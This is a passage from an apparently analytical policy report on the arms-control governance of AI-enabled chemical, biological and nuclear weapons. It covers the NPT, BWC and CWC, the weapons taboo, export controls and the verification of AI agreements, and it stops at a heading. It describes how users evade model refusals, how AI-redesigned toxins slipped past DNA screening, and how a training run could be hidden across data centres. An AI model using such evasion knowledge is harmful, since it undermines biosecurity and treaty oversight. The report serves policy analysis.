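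Just before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that would be enough for around ten weapons. Once inspectors lose track of such material, they have to find the containers and measure them again. Better image analysis would not replace this work, because a satellite can photograph a blocked tunnel but not the contents of a cylinder inside it.

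Iran was already cooperating poorly with inspectors, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel's first strike. But the bombing gave Iran a reason to restrict inspectors further, and other governments may now suspect that declaring a site helps an enemy target it. Hiding a site does not guarantee its safety either, since Israel destroyed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007.

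### Guarding against thieves and saboteurs

Safeguards are designed to detect a government diverting its own nuclear material. Nuclear security is a separate task, stopping thieves, terrorists and saboteurs, and governments largely handle it themselves. A safeguards inspector can confirm that no plutonium is missing from a store without checking whether the guards could stop an armed gang.

The main treaty on nuclear security is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to nuclear material and facilities within each country, and requires parties to protect them against theft and sabotage. More than 130 states have joined the amended version. The treaty sets out general principles, which states apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and it provides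 no inspectors.

The IAEA publishes more detailed guidance on guards, barriers, computer security and staff vetting, but the guidance is not binding in itself. A government can invite foreign experts to review its arrangements, and the IAEA has organised about a hundred of these visits since the 1990s. The host decides whether to publish the results. Governments have good reason for secrecy, because a list of weak points would help an attacker, but secrecy also lets a country with poor security avoid outside scrutiny altogether.

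AI matters more for protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattack than for safeguards, because an attacker does not have to build a bomb. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz even though their controls were not connected to the internet. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, and writing it took great skill. AI that finds software flaws and writes attack code could put parts of that work within reach of less capable groups. Plants can limit the damage with shutdown systems that do not depend on computers an attacker might reach.

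Insiders are harder to guard against. In 2014 somebody drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, which shut down a reactor for months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly established who did it. Software that monitors door records and computer use might flag a malicious insider earlier, though it would also flag employees covering a colleague's shift. An insider could also ask an AI model how a system works, which avoids alerting a colleague by asking them.

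Export controls cover design knowledge as well as equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal arrangement of 48 exporting countries, lists sensitive technology that its members should license, including technical data and some software. But an AI model might assemble advice on centrifuges from thousands of public papers, none of which needed a licence. Anyone building the centrifuges would still have to obtain special steel or carbon fibre, high-speed motors and other parts that suppliers can recognise. Controls on goods will therefore probably stay effective for longer than controls on know-how.

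### Human control over nuclear weapons

None of these arrangements governs how the nuclear powers command their own arsenals. The danger there is that AI could make the decision to launch or influence it through the information it supplies.

The nuclear powers have gone furthest in addressing the danger that AI could take over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026) recounts that the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of these decisions, and that China and the United States made a similar statement in 2024. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised "decisive human involvement and judgment", apparently for the first time.

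These promises do less to protect against bad information. According to an Arms Control Association analysis, AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had reasons to doubt the satellites and decided that it was a false alarm. If the same faulty software had processed an officer's radar, satellite and intelligence reports, they might all agree, and the officer might have no such doubts.

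### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties had a chance to turn the national promises into a shared commitment when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Like the BWC's parties, they decide by consensus, and their two previous review conferences had ended without agreement. The United States blocked it in 2015 over a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

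The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early and revised it four times. The commitment to human control appeared only in the first three versions.

| Text | Date in May | Wording on AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| First revision | 13 | New reference to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
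| Second revision | 17 | "Full and effective" human control, and reducing the risks of AI |
| Third revision | 21 | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Fourth revision | 22 | The same general phrase |

Many states had supported the original wording, and several wanted it to be stronger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) reports that the third revision removed the wording.

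Russia probably led the opposition, but the official records do not prove it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms the deletion without naming a country. Belousov's *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026) set out Russia's position on disarmament without mentioning AI, but he delivered it on 5 May, the day before the first draft appeared. The drafting session was closed to observers on 19 May at the request of some parties, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), and the wording was deleted two days later.

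The evidence that Russia objected to the language comes from later accounts. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia called the reference unnecessary. The two accounts agree, but neither identifies the meeting where Russia objected. The objection would fit Russia's claim that it already keeps humans in control.

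The other nuclear powers had little reason to defend the sentence. Strategic Simplicity notes that they had also opposed a Mexican resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly the previous autumn. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that all five worked together at the conference to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The five seem willing to describe human control as their own policy but not to let 186 other states hold them to it.

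The conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, not AI. The United States insisted that the text criticise Iran, and the final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected to the removal of an earlier reference to the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States had opposed that reference. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced one of the two countries to reject it publicly, but he instead announced that there was no consensus.

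The parties also failed to agree on a smaller reform. The United States proposed adopting the section on the treaty's review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected. That section would have let other states question the nuclear powers about their national reports, although *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the last draft had already made those discussions private. The next review conference is in 2031.

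### What biology could borrow

The nuclear regime adapts better in its daily work than at its conferences. Safeguards agreements stay in force when a review conference fails, and the IAEA can test new software without every NPT party's approval. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) still credits the NPT with supporting a global safeguards system. The BWC has nothing comparable, so a failed meeting can stop most of its work. A permanent technical body with a secure budget and a clear mandate would be the most valuable feature for the BWC to copy.

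The Additional Protocol is also a useful model for declarations. It requires states to declare research before any nuclear material is involved, and a biological version could require governments to declare computational design work in their biodefence programmes. It could also give inspectors short-notice access to resolve a specific question, without every visit amounting to an accusation. Acquisition path analysis, which researchers have already tried on biology, could help decide what to ask governments.

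Nuclear material accounting will not work for biology. DNA synthesis is perhaps the closest biological equivalent to enrichment, since most designs have to go through it, but the machines are much smaller and more common, and a few molecules of the product can be copied indefinitely. Swabs would help only sometimes. Enriched uranium in a workshop is suspicious, but anthrax DNA may have come from the soil. A match to a genome not found in nature would be much stronger evidence.

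Expert reviews of security would be easier to set up than inspections. Visiting specialists could check how a high-containment or automated laboratory vets its staff, protects its computers and controls remote access. If the reviews were voluntary and confidential, as they are for nuclear plants, the laboratories that most needed them could decline. Governments that fund foreign laboratories could make a review a condition of funding.

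## The taboo against these weapons and codes of conduct for scientists

Inspectors, customs officers and police can stop only the work they find out about. Otherwise, safety depends on people who could make or use these weapons choosing not to. Many scholars think this restraint is strong enough to call a taboo. A taboo works without inspectors, but it restrains only the people who share it, and AI may change who does.

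### Taboo, law or lack of interest

A taboo works through shared revulsion rather than a legal ban or penalty. The revulsion is so strong that people do not seriously consider the act, even when it would help them. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair and colleagues, 2022) calls this quality, which separates a taboo from an ordinary norm, "unthinkingness". Armies may also avoid a weapon because it is not very useful. Gas drifts with the wind and masks stop much of it, while germs take days to work and may infect the attacker's own side.

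The political scientist Richard Price made the best-known case for a chemical weapons taboo in a 1997 book. He argued that gas is not obviously crueller than shellfire, so its stigma must have come from history. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague renounced gas shells before any army relied on them. Old contempt for poison as a coward's weapon and the idea that civilised countries do not use it also contributed to the stigma.

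Critics think strategy explains states' restraint better than revulsion does. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, cite research showing that states seeking weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have a nuclear bomb. If revulsion were the reason for restraint, getting the bomb would make no difference. Michelle Bentley, another political scientist, argues that the taboo had a harmful effect in Syria, where the fixation on gas drew attention away from the conventional weapons that did nearly all the killing.

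### What the record supports

The explanations often predict the same behaviour, so the informative cases are those in which a government would have gained from using the weapon and had little to fear.

In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. According to an account that Allison and colleagues cite, Hitler held back mainly because he feared gas attacks on Germany. Price objects that both sides could also retaliate for the bombing of cities, yet they bombed cities anyway. But moral revulsion did not stop Churchill from asking his military chiefs in July 1944 for a "cold-blooded calculation" about gassing Germany. They advised against it on practical grounds.

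The Pacific war in 1945 is the better test of the taboo, because Japan could barely have retaliated and the United States had not yet joined the Geneva Protocol. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and American forces kept that promise despite heavy casualties in the island battles. Using gas was not unthinkable, since the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the idea in May 1945. But something besides law and fear of retaliation seems to have held the Americans back, though the war ended before they had to decide whether to use gas in an invasion of Japan.

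That restraint did not protect everyone. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, and Japan used gas and germs in China. Germany murdered Jews with gas in extermination camps but refrained from using it at the front. The victims could not retaliate in kind, which is what the strategic explanation would predict, and the killers regarded them as inferior, which fits Price's point about "civilised" warfare.

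Iraq attacked Iran with gas from 1983 to 1988, and its attack on Halabja killed thousands of Kurdish civilians. The Security Council condemned chemical attacks in the war but imposed no sanctions, so the taboo was weak among states outside the war too. Syria's attacks brought a stronger reaction. Assad joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American strikes, but his forces kept using chemical weapons.

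Assassins have also used nerve agents. Attackers killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, and others used Novichoks against Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. Guns would have been simpler to use. The attackers may have hoped that doctors would miss the poison, or they may have wanted to send a message through the horror these weapons cause, in which case the taboo made nerve agents more attractive.

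Governments accused of using these weapons nearly always deny it. Iraq did so for years, until its foreign minister admitted chemical use in July 1988 and said Iran had started it. Supporters of the taboo see denial as a sign of respect for the norm. Denial does show that governments expect consequences for admitting use, but those consequences could be sanctions as easily as disgust. And a leader who orders an attack and then lies about it plainly did not find the act unthinkable.

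Biological weapons have the best record of non-use, with no state confirmed to have used them in war since 1945. CBW Events gives the BWC major credit for keeping them from spreading as widely as many people feared. The Soviet programme shows that a state can build such weapons for decades without using them, so any taboo on use is stronger than the one on possession. Doubts about the weapons' military value may explain this restraint as much as morality does. If AI helped a government design an agent that was more predictable, or that spared its own troops, those doubts would shrink and restraint would depend more on the taboo.

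### What surveys find

Leaders who might order an attack rarely take part in surveys, so most of the experimental evidence comes from the public. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war in which the United States considers striking a Chinese or Russian arms factory to help Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of strikes. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") and the chance of success (65% or 95%) so that they could separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its results.

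The death toll mattered most to respondents. With deaths and success held equal, they still preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Approval of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was similar, and each was more than half a standard deviation below approval of conventional weapons. The scenario was unrealistic for biological weapons, because germs cannot destroy a factory. Respondents may have reacted to the word "biological" without picturing an attack, but a taboo on a whole category of weapon would probably work that way.

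*The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) tested 2,350 Americans and Britons and found more aversion to chemical than to nuclear strikes, even though respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and indiscriminate. A follow-up found that people associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers. This is good evidence for Price's view that the stigma depends more on association than on physical effects. Allison and colleagues suggest that their ranking differs because they did not prompt people to think about rogue states. Because the order changes so easily, which weapon comes last deserves little weight.

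Some people also hide their real opinions. Blair and colleagues used list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half the respondents see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with it. Three such experiments indicated that 10% to 17% of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. These people have not internalised the taboo, but they know others would judge them for breaking it.

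Work on nuclear weapons gives more reason for caution. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that the public's aversion to using them was weak and depended largely on whether a strike would be militarily useful. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Support also rose for a strike that would kill thousands of civilians when the alternative would kill millions. The taboo against chemical and biological weapons might be just as vulnerable to this "lesser evil" reasoning.

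Public opinion may be a poor guide to what leaders would do. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial differences between elite and public views. Researchers have studied biological weapons much less than nuclear ones, so there is little evidence that the public finds them especially abhorrent.

### Whom the taboo reaches

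The taboo influences states most easily. A government has allies, trade and a reputation to lose, and it needs officers and scientists who will carry out its orders. An armed group that wants public sympathy has similar but smaller worries. But groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda may value a weapon because other people find it horrifying. Aum Shinrikyo's leader preached that the world was about to end, and Osama bin Laden described acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a religious duty.

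A lone attacker has even less to lose, and may want notoriety. Until now, the main obstacle for such a person has been other people's consciences, because someone who could not make a weapon alone had to approach specialists, any of whom might refuse, ask questions or call the police.

A norm among professionals is a weaker barrier when outsiders need fewer of them. Suppose a project needs five specialists, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing or reporting it. All five would cooperate only about 3% of the time. If AI replaced four of them, the remaining one would cooperate half the time. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real recruits' decisions are not independent. A cult picks believers, and a government can order people to work.

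The taboo has never stopped all scientists from working on these weapons. Fritz Haber, who led Germany's gas programme in the First World War, received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry soon afterwards. A trained chemist made Aum Shinrikyo's sarin. Vladimir Pasechnik and Vil Mirzayanov exposed Soviet weapons work, but tens of thousands of their colleagues did not.

AI has not yet replaced the specialists either. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People built it, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies and fixed some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they do not show a novice could do dangerous work. Still, a technician who refills a machine cannot refuse to help with a plan they know nothing about.

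### Putting the norm into the model

AI developers can reply that they have built the norm into their models. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that forbid their models to help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. This improves on human conscience in one respect, because the same rule applies in every conversation and nobody can bribe a model or recruit it to a cause. A university's code of conduct restrains only the people who work there and take it seriously.

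An AI model's refusal is a weaker safeguard than a reluctant colleague. A chemist who knows the person asking can notice odd behaviour over months, whereas a chatbot may receive only one harmless-looking piece of a plan. The user can also rephrase the question, try another company's model or retrain an open model to comply. A scientist can expose a weapons programme, as Pasechnik did when he defected, but a model's refusal alerts nobody unless the company notices the warning signs and reports them.

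The norm among AI developers of refusing to help with these weapons is also new, and it can lose them customers, because biologists whose legitimate questions are refused may switch to another provider. Chemists and biologists have debated chemical and biological weapons for a century, yet many still learn little about those debates, and software engineers usually learn less. Professional codes are one way to teach them, if such codes work.

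### Two sets of guidelines

Chemists from more than 20 countries drafted the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with the OPCW's support. The guidelines' central principle is that chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. Other sections cover sustainability, education, awareness of misuse, ethics, safety and security, accountability, oversight and the exchange of information. The guidelines are meant as material for other codes, and in 2016 a workshop organised by the American Chemical Society used them to write a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics.

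The biological counterpart, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, began with a draft code that China and Pakistan proposed to BWC parties in 2015. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) describes a 2018 workshop in Tianjin, after which the American centre and Tianjin University developed a new text with scientists from 21 countries. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed this text, and Zhang (2021) sent it to the UN with the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

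The ten guidelines cover ethics, law, responsible research, research participants, risk management, training, publication, public engagement, institutions and international cooperation. Under them, scientists should consider biosecurity "at all stages of scientific research", and scientists and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks. Funders and research institutions should make sure that nobody uses their expertise or equipment for harm.

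The text does not mention AI, though it lists "data" among the things to protect from misuse. Under the guideline on risk, developers of a biological AI model would assess the danger before choosing training data, when they can still leave out the most hazardous sequences. The guideline on publication would cover the release of the model's weights. But the text addresses scientists, research institutions and governments, so a software company could easily conclude that the guidelines do not apply to it.

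### Whether codes change behaviour

There is very little evidence that codes of conduct change what scientists do. No published trial has shown that the Hague or Tianjin guidelines stopped or altered a dangerous experiment. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider their profession's main code of ethics made no detectable difference to their answers. The experiment tested a brief reminder, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of training, but it is a reason to doubt that circulating a document would change how AI companies behave.

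Many life scientists would not know what a biosecurity code is meant to protect. In the 2000s Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars with scientists in more than a dozen countries and found that most knew little about the BWC.

Codes can also help indirectly. A junior researcher who is uneasy about an experiment can cite a written rule, and a university can discipline someone who ignored it. A funder can go further and make compliance a condition of a grant, which makes the code more like regulation. Researchers could test whether codes help by introducing one, with training and a reporting channel, in some laboratories before others, then comparing how many risky projects staff refer for review.

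### Endorse, acknowledge or take note

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, introduced the Tianjin guidelines at a BWC expert meeting in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. Wang, in the *South China Morning Post*, linked the initiative to China's wish for a bigger role in biosecurity during its dispute with Washington over the origins of COVID-19. The United States nevertheless supported endorsing the guidelines at the 2022 review conference, as did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), which argued that biology had no broadly accepted international principles of this kind. The conference ended without an endorsement, and diplomats have since been negotiating which verb should describe the states' position on the guidelines.

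| Wording | Who proposed or accepted it |
|---|---|
| "Endorse" | China and Pakistan, in a paper for the 2022 review conference |
| "Welcome", as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use | The BWC Working Group chair's draft of October 2025 |
| "Acknowledge" | China, in August 2026, as the least it would accept |
| "Take note" | Iran, in August 2026 |
| No mention at all | The United States, in August 2026 |

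To endorse a text is to approve of its contents. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note" signals neither approval nor disapproval. "Acknowledge" lies between the two, and none of these verbs would create obligations for laboratories.

CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) attributes the American reversal to political change in Washington. In December 2025, the United States said it could not endorse the Tianjin text unless others were mentioned too. That objection was fair, and delegates could have met it by adding the Hague guidelines and WHO's research framework to the sentence. It is a weaker justification for deleting the sentence, as the United States requested in August 2026. CBW Events recorded no settlement by the end of that session.

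Universities can adopt the guidelines whatever the diplomats decide, so a weak verb would make little practical difference to them. A strong verb would mostly help officials in countries that are writing their first code and need an agreed model to show their ministers. Those officials would gain more from an added paragraph on AI developers, but none of the competing wordings would add one.

American and Chinese experts have found it easier to agree outside the treaty, where they do not have to satisfy nearly 190 states. In February 2026, after unofficial talks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It calls for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology. The statement does not bind either government.

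## Adapting the treaties, working outside them or writing new ones

Governments that want more than unofficial statements can adapt the existing treaties, work in smaller groups outside them, or negotiate new agreements that deal with AI directly. All three rely on the same few diplomats and technical experts, so it matters which one governments try first.

### Adapting what exists

The main reason to adapt the old treaties is that they already have members. The BWC and the CWC bind the United States, China, Russia and nearly every other country, and their bans already apply to weapons made with AI's help. A new treaty would start with no parties and might never attract all three. Advocates of a stronger BWC include the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Guterres, who asked delegates on 7 December to give the treaty's planned new bodies enough people and resources to succeed, Hürriyet Daily News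 reported.

The available routes differ mainly in who can block them:

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it covers | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding at a BWC review conference | Every party, by consensus | All parties, as a guide to the treaty's meaning | The 2006 declaration on components of agents |
| BWC amendment | A majority of parties (95 of 189) | Only the states that accept it | None; Iran proposed an explicit ban on use in 1996 without success |
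| OPCW decision | Two-thirds of those voting, if consensus fails | All parties, though outvoted states may dispute it | The 2021 decision on aerosols of drugs |
| Change to the CWC's schedules | No objection within 90 days of a Council recommendation; otherwise the same vote | All parties | The Novichok entries of 2019 |
| New Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Every UN member | Resolution 1540 |

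A BWC amendment on AI would be slow and would bind only the states that accepted it, so the states most worth binding could decline. The OPCW's member states have a better option. They could vote to declare that designing a toxic chemical on a computer, for use as a weapon, counts as developing a chemical weapon. That would settle the question for chemistry, while the BWC's parties may leave it open for years. The OPCW's members interpreted the Chemical Weapons Convention in much the same way in their 2021 vote on aerosols.

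The Security Council can act fastest. It adopted Resolution 1373, which made every state criminalise the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1540 took about seven months from President George W. Bush's first call for it. An updated Resolution 1540 could explicitly require states to regulate DNA synthesis, remote laboratories and the most hazardous biological models, instead of relying on national control lists. But the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, could each veto any rule that burdened their own industry.

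Giordano suggests a way to get some of the same benefit without a new resolution. BWC parties would write specific benchmarks for licensing laboratories, overseeing the riskiest ones and enforcing the law, and tie them to the duties states already have under Resolution 1540. States that could not meet the benchmarks would get help. The benchmarks would make the resolution's vague demand for "appropriate effective" laws somewhat more specific. Giordano also proposes peer-review visits to laboratories, and calls the scheme "verification-adjacent" because nobody can fully verify work that has both peaceful and hostile uses.

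A serious weakness of adapting the treaties is that the governments with the most to lose can usually stop it. Benchmarks would need consensus in Geneva, where delegates have spent four years on recommendations that any party can still block.

### The Geneva Protocol as a fallback

If the BWC talks fail, some of their work could move to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Guthrie suggests this forum in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), after hearing individual delegates, though not whole delegations, wonder about alternatives to the BWC. The Protocol has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, and it would suit investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice that supports them.

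The parties to the Geneva Protocol hold no regular meetings, so a government would have to convene a conference. France, which keeps the original treaty, did this in January 1989 after Iraq's gas attacks. Delegations from 149 states, including some that had not joined the Protocol, met in Paris and agreed a declaration that supported the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged violations. A similar conference in 2028 could set up a science panel and a fund to train biological investigators.

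The Geneva Protocol would be a narrow substitute for the BWC. It bans only use, so its scientists could advise on how to recognise an AI-designed agent in a patient's sample but would have a weak claim to study how a state might develop one. It has about 45 fewer parties than the BWC, and Russia and Iran, which belong to it, could ask for consensus there too. Developing countries might stay away because the move would leave out their claims to technology. The Protocol seems worth reviving for investigations, whatever happens to the BWC, but it can't do much about AI before an attack.

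### Working in smaller groups

The Australia Group is the most developed of the coalitions. It began in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons from Western countries. It has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and Australia provides its permanent chair and secretariat. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes five common lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Both equipment lists include related technology and software.

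Australia Group members write the group's lists into their own export laws and tell one another when they refuse a licence. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* identifies two key provisions in the guidelines the group adopted in 2002. One is a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, and the other, "no undercut", is meant to stop a refused buyer from going to another supplier. Suppose Germany refuses to license a large fermenter for an institute it suspects. If the institute then orders a near-identical one from a Japanese company, Japan must consult Germany before approving the sale. Japan could still approve it, because the guidelines are not legally binding. If the institute ordered from a supplier in China, which is not a member, no consultation would be required.

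The group could apply the same system to AI. A government would propose a list entry, technical experts would examine it, and a meeting of licensing officials would decide by consensus. The officials can also approve entries between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline. Members set a precedent with software in 2021, when they agreed to control programs for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic parts from digital sequences.

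So far the Australia Group has only talked about AI. At the June 2026 plenary, members updated their lists but, on AI, "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* argues that the group should make work on AI a priority. According to Brockmann, members hesitate because officials find it hard to define an item while its technical features are still changing, and because they worry about losing business. Many therefore prefer to warn companies and rely on the catch-all rule. The group's published criteria for controls also include enforceability (Australia Group), which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download.

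Legitimacy is a harder problem for the Australia Group than speed. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, though Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have formally promised to follow its rules from outside. China, which has a large DNA synthesis industry, has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions criticising such groups on behalf of countries that want technology for peaceful uses. Because Russia is not a member, the group has avoided the deadlock that has slowed other export control bodies since 2022. American support is less certain than it was. Brockmann sees signs that the Trump administration prefers controls aimed at particular countries.

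Other coalitions spend money or write standards instead of licensing exports. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction has about 30 members and pays for projects such as securing laboratories and training officials. The G8 launched it in 2002, and the G7 has led it since Russia was suspended from the G8 in 2014. The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025) listed evolving biological threats and emerging technologies among its concerns. The partnership could fund DNA screening or safer laboratory software in countries that cannot afford them, and recipients do not have to join anything. But it depends on donors and cannot require a government to accept a project.

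The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body in Geneva, offers free software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that some screening software often missed their genes. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to fix it, and the repaired tools caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. IBBIS now handles requests to see the sensitive data, in one of the few working examples of controlled access to hazardous AI research. No treaty body could have arranged this so quickly, but companies don't have to use IBBIS's software, and an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen its orders.

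The AIxBio Global Forum, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative runs, brings AI developers and biosecurity specialists together to agree on risks and safeguards. It has no power over its participants. The network of national AI institutes has more technical capacity. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in November 2024 to compare methods of testing models. Some of the institutes examine new models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge before release, usually by agreement with the developer. China is not a member, so the network has no inside access to the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models.

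These groups can act within months and their members mostly trust one another, which is also why they reach few of the governments and companies they worry about.

### What a new agreement would check

Proposals for new agreements range from a single rule on weapons to limits on all the most powerful AI. (President Trump's plan to verify the BWC with AI would use the technology without restricting it.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives an example of a narrow rule. Before anyone deployed a powerful model widely, tests would have to measure how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the developer would have to reduce any unmanageable risk.

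To check such a rule, inspectors must know that the tested model is the one the company deploys. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test with code both sides have approved, inside a protected part of a chip where neither can copy the other's secrets. They doubt that current chips could resist a determined government. They also warn that the science of testing is immature, so inspectors might confirm a result without knowing how much it means.

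Limits on training need different checks. Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips, by counting them in data centres and installing cameras, or by estimating each chip's location from how long it takes to respond to distant servers. They would then have to show that nobody had used the chips for a banned training run. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records reliably account for 7 million, only 200,000 are unexplained, so a banned run that needed 5 million could not have happened there alone. The run could have been split across 25 such centres, with 200,000 chip-hours hidden at each. Scher and Thiergart consider training spread over many sites a real difficulty and think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones.

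Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If development started in January 2027, they would be in wide use some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would weaken this approach. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who are trying to hide their training.

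Simpler methods could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could visit data centres immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, neither of which needs new technology. The history of the Soviet biological programme supports the case for whistleblowers, although only a few of its tens of thousands of workers ever spoke out.

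This approach is harder to apply to biological weapons because many biological models need far less computing power than the projects Baker and colleagues consider, which use thousands of chips for months. The largest version of Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, less than a quarter of the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A limit on frontier AI would therefore affect chatbots more than the tools that design proteins and genomes. A 2023 US executive order tried to cover smaller biological models by setting their reporting threshold a thousand times lower than for other models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty could copy that lower threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch many more universities and companies.

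### Exit clauses and a new agency

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the NATO countries and China accepting a cap on AI training. None of the existing treaties Finke examined, including the BWC, sets criteria for when its restrictions have achieved their purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the cap.

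A state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice, compared with three under the BWC. Four months is about how long the fastest builders have needed to complete a large AI data centre, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began catching up. The notice period is short for a treaty about trust, but with a longer one, a government that felt trapped might cheat instead of leaving. The conditions for raising the cap are a larger risk, because companies would have billions of dollars at stake in how the new organisation judged them.

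Several proposals include a permanent agency. Haydn Belfield's, which Ansari summarises, combines an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. The nuclear comparison works best for chips, which are scarce, come from few factories and can be counted. It works badly for finished models, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, and inspectors cannot account for the copies as they do for plutonium. An agency modelled on the OPCW would focus more on declarations and company visits. That seems closer to what biological models need, but the agency would also face the OPCW's problems with funding and undeclared sites.

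Both models took years to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and its comprehensive safeguards came only after the NPT. Negotiators set up their first working group on the CWC in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997.

### Would anyone sign?

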